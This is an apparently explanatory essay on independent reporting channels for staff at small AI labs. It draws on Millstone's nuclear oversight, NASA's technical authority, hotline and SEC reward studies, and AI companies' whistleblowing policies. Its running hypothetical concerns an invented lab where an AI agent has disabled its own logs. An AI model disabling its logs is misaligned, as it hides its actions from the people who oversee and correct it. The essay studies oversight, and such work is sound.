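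The owner hired Little Harbor Consultants. The contract barred the firm from working for the owner for 12 months after the oversight ended, to reduce its incentive to flatter the owner in the hope of more work. One reactor restarted in July 1998. Six months later, Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, recommended ending the order. He cited good results from employee surveys and the NRC's own inspections, along with a substantial fall in allegations, which alone could have meant that workers had given up reporting concerns.

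Travers also agreed to let the company drop the 12-month ban so it could keep using the same consultants. He thought they had proved their independence, and some local residents wanted them to stay. But the firm would now depend on the owner for future work.

Millstone is probably the closest precedent for a company paying an outsider to hear its employees' concerns, but the arrangement worked while the owner was under unusual pressure. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), the NRC fined the owner a then-record $2.1 million, and repair bills and lost revenue nearly bankrupted it. A 15-person AI lab needs no operating license, so no regulator can keep its product off the market until the founder treats employees better.

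### NASA's technical authority

In February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles before, and NASA had gradually come to accept these strikes, much as it had accepted eroded O-rings before the Challenger disaster.

The accident board wanted to take the power to accept such problems away from the managers responsible for the schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, in Warwick's report for FlightGlobal. Spaceflight Now reproduces the board's recommendation for an independent technical authority, which would set the technical standards, be the only body able to grant exceptions, decide what counted as an anomaly and check for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund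 the authority directly, so the shuttle program could not cut its budget.

An authority that must approve exceptions before a launch differs from a reporting channel because nobody has to complain. If the invented lab had one, the six disabled logs would stop the launch until the authority granted an exception. The researcher would only have to report her results, without accusing anyone of recklessness. But somebody other than the founder would have to pay the person who grants exceptions.

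NASA adopted the idea and now divides the authority among engineering, safety and health officials, but the agency still has problems. NASA's summary of its safety panel's 2025 report includes technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges. Faults in Boeing's Starliner capsule also left two astronauts stranded on the International Space Station. After an investigation, NASA's administrator said in 2026 that the most troubling failure was in "decision making and leadership", as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA Report Reveals the Failures That Left Two Astronauts Stranded*. An independent office evidently can't make up for every weakness in an organization's leaders, though this doesn't prove that the technical authority failed.

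### Do hotlines and rewards work?

In the best-known study of company hotlines, from 2020, accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analyzed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 US public companies. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer lawsuits and government fines, and to pay less in settlements and penalties. AIWI cites the study in its campaign for better whistleblowing policies.

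The finding is useful for answering executives who treat a busy hotline as a sign of trouble. A company with fewer problems can get more reports if its staff report a larger share of those problems. For example, if staff report 80 percent of 50 problems at one company and 20 percent of 100 problems at another, the first company gets 40 reports and the second gets 20.

But the finding doesn't prove that hotlines reduce lawsuits. In the example, the first company may have both fewer problems and more reports because its managers are honest and listen well. Buying the same hotline wouldn't change the second company's managers. Well-run companies may also spend more on both hotlines and lawyers who keep them out of court. A stronger test would introduce hotlines at randomly chosen companies, which nobody seems to have done.

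The study also covered public companies, most of them far bigger than a start-up. At a rate of 1.5 hotline reports a year per 100 employees, a lab of 15 would get one report about every four and a half years, so its founder could infer nothing from a year without reports.

#### Paying people who report

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when their original information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. For the researcher, this reward can offset *C*, the harm that punishment would do her. If the SEC collected $2 million, a 10 percent award would cover the $200,000 she expects to lose.

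There is some evidence that the program deters fraud. In a 2022 study, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies newly exposed to the program with companies already covered by similar state laws. They estimated that it made accounting fraud 12 to 22 percent less likely. This is better evidence of cause than the hotline study offers, because companies did not choose the change in the law. But researchers can only estimate undetected fraud, and the two groups of companies may have differed in other ways.

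British financial regulators looked at the American program of paying whistleblowers in 2014 and decided against copying it. They saw no evidence that rewards produced more or better reports, and noted that few people receive one. Critics also worry that employees will bypass their managers, or wait while the harm grows because a bigger penalty brings a bigger reward. The SEC partly addresses this by treating a report as made on the date the employee first reported internally, provided she goes to the SEC within 120 days. The SEC's 2021 figures suggest that most people who earn a reward tried internally first.

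Whistleblower rewards fit AI safety poorly for now. They are a share of a penalty, so someone who reports a danger that breaks no law would earn nothing. Even California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which would not exceed the SEC's threshold for a reward. A small lab may also be unable to pay a large fine.

### What AI companies have promised

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. That July, insiders had complained that its confidentiality agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before speaking to regulators, which OpenAI denied. Transformer judged the policy to be general, with few specific guarantees. It also pointed out that reports go through OpenAI's legal team, which would have to defend the company if a report led to a lawsuit. An employee could reasonably doubt this team's independence, even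 if everyone on it is honest.

In December 2025, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to publish its own policy without being prompted by a scandal or a direct demand from regulators. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, welcomed this but wanted to see whether Anthropic would also publish figures on how people used its channels and what happened to their reports.

AIWI compares six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral, on three levels of openness:

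| What the company has made public | Companies that AIWI credits |
|---|---|
| That it has a policy | All six |
| The policy itself | OpenAI |
| Results, such as how many people reported and how many then left | None |

The table may predate Anthropic's publication. It also measures only openness, so a company could publish a bad policy and still move up a level. AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing their whistleblowing policies, which contain no trade secrets, and that publication lets outsiders find gaps in them. It cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 percent of which published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

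Insiders' distrust goes beyond the wording. AIWI's research suggests that some AI employees expect a report to achieve nothing, or suspect that the channel is a trap. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically received a notice when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. This is one person's account, and the notice could have been an ordinary feature of the training software. But an employee who heard about it might be afraid even to find out how to report.

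#### A good score for a written promise

In December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI rated the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies, which describe how the companies will manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework on 65 criteria that draw on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. xAI's framework scored 75 percent on the "speak-up culture" criterion.

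That score covers only xAI's written commitments. Stelling and colleagues caution that such commitments may not reflect what a company does, and that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were. Three months before the assessment, xAI had dismissed Devin Kim, who alleges that it punished him for pressing safety concerns. If a court upholds his claim, the score will still be accurate, because it does not measure how managers behave.

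A written promise has some value, since an employee can quote it and a court may hold the company to it. To judge whether the company keeps it, an outsider would want to know how many people had used the channel, how long they waited for an answer and how many still worked there a year later. At a lab of 15 people, publishing those figures could reveal who reported. The lab could instead let an outsider interview staff in confidence and publish only whether the company has kept its promise.

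### Options for a 15-person lab

A small lab can't build its own compliance department, but it could have staff report concerns to someone who doesn't depend on the founder. Nobody appears to have tested any such channel at a small AI lab.

| Option | Who pays | What the recipient could compel | How secrets stay protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman shared by several labs | The labs in advance, or their funders | Whatever the contract allows, such as access to logs or a short delay | A confidentiality agreement, with files staying on the lab's own systems |
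| Named independent director | The lab | Access to records and a board discussion, but seldom a majority vote | The director's existing duty of confidentiality |
| Channel that a funder requires | The funder | Answers, if later payments depend on them | A ban on sharing details with rival labs in which the funder has a stake |
| Outside legal-support body | Donors | Nothing | Lawyer-client confidentiality, if a lawyer handles the case |

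The legal-support body is the easiest to start with, because groups such as AIWI already help insiders and the founder doesn't have to agree to it. A lawyer can tell the researcher which concerns she is legally protected in reporting and how to report them safely. An independent expert could answer a general question about agents that disable their logs without learning where she works. Their advice would help her judge the problem but wouldn't make the founder wait. US law lets employees give trade secrets to a lawyer in confidence to report a suspected violation of law, but this may not cover a result that is dangerous without being illegal.

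An independent director can see more and already has a duty to keep the company's secrets. But the post is worth little if the founder can remove the director for asking awkward questions. A fixed term would help, with early removal only if the lead funder agrees, and so would a small budget for hiring an engineer. The director also needs relevant expertise, which the retired admiral on OceanGate's board lacked.

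A funder can require a reporting channel in its grant or investment agreement before the money arrives, when the founder is most willing to accept conditions. Employees could report to the shared ombudsman, who would tell the funder only if the founder refused to respond. This would ease employees' fear that a report could end the funding.

#### How a shared ombudsman could work

If 20 labs of 15 people each shared an ombudsman and a part-time engineer at a total cost of $500,000 a year, each lab would pay $25,000, a twelfth of what the invented lab would lose from a two-week delay. The labs could pay three years in advance into a common fund, so that no founder could cut off the money after an unwelcome finding. The ombudsman would also agree not to take other work from any of the labs for a year after leaving, as Millstone's contract originally required.

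Each lab's contract would explicitly allow staff to tell the ombudsman about confidential work. This matters because OpenAI fired three researchers for allegedly sharing information outside the company. The ombudsman could read logs on the lab's premises and would not need access to the model or its training code. A founder might still object that one person would know the weaknesses of 20 competitors. The labs could reduce that risk by limiting what the ombudsman may copy, but the ombudsman could still remember secrets they had seen.

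An ombudsman who serves 20 labs can give a researcher some anonymity when passing on a general warning. If the ombudsman told all 20 that an agent at one of them had disabled its log, each founder could suspect any of the other 19 labs. But to stop a particular launch, the ombudsman has to tell that lab's founder what is wrong, which makes it obvious who reported it.

At a small lab, the channel would therefore have to do less to hide her identity and more to improve her chance of success. If the risk of punishment stayed the same, she would speak once that chance rose above 60 percent. If the contract let the ombudsman delay one launch a year by two weeks, and she expected a 70 percent chance of getting the delay, speaking would be worth $35,000 to her, against an expected cost of $30,000. An ombudsman who could only pass on the message might raise her chance to 30 percent, which is worth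 $15,000, so she would stay quiet.

The power to delay could also make the founder angrier. If that raised the chance of punishment from 15 to 20 percent, the expected cost would be $40,000, and a 70 percent chance of success would no longer be enough. The contract would need to protect her from retaliation. For instance, it could require the lab to pay her a year's salary and let her options keep vesting if it dismissed her within 12 months of a report without showing an unrelated reason. Someone other than the founder would have to judge whether the reason was unrelated.

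Founders have good reason to hesitate, since the ombudsman might misunderstand the technology and an employee could file a report out of spite. But allowing only one delay a year would limit the damage to about $300,000 at the invented lab, and the founder would decide again after the two weeks. The ombudsman would also have to answer within a day or two. Even the NRC's trial cases took more than a week, and by then the agent would already be handling customers' email.
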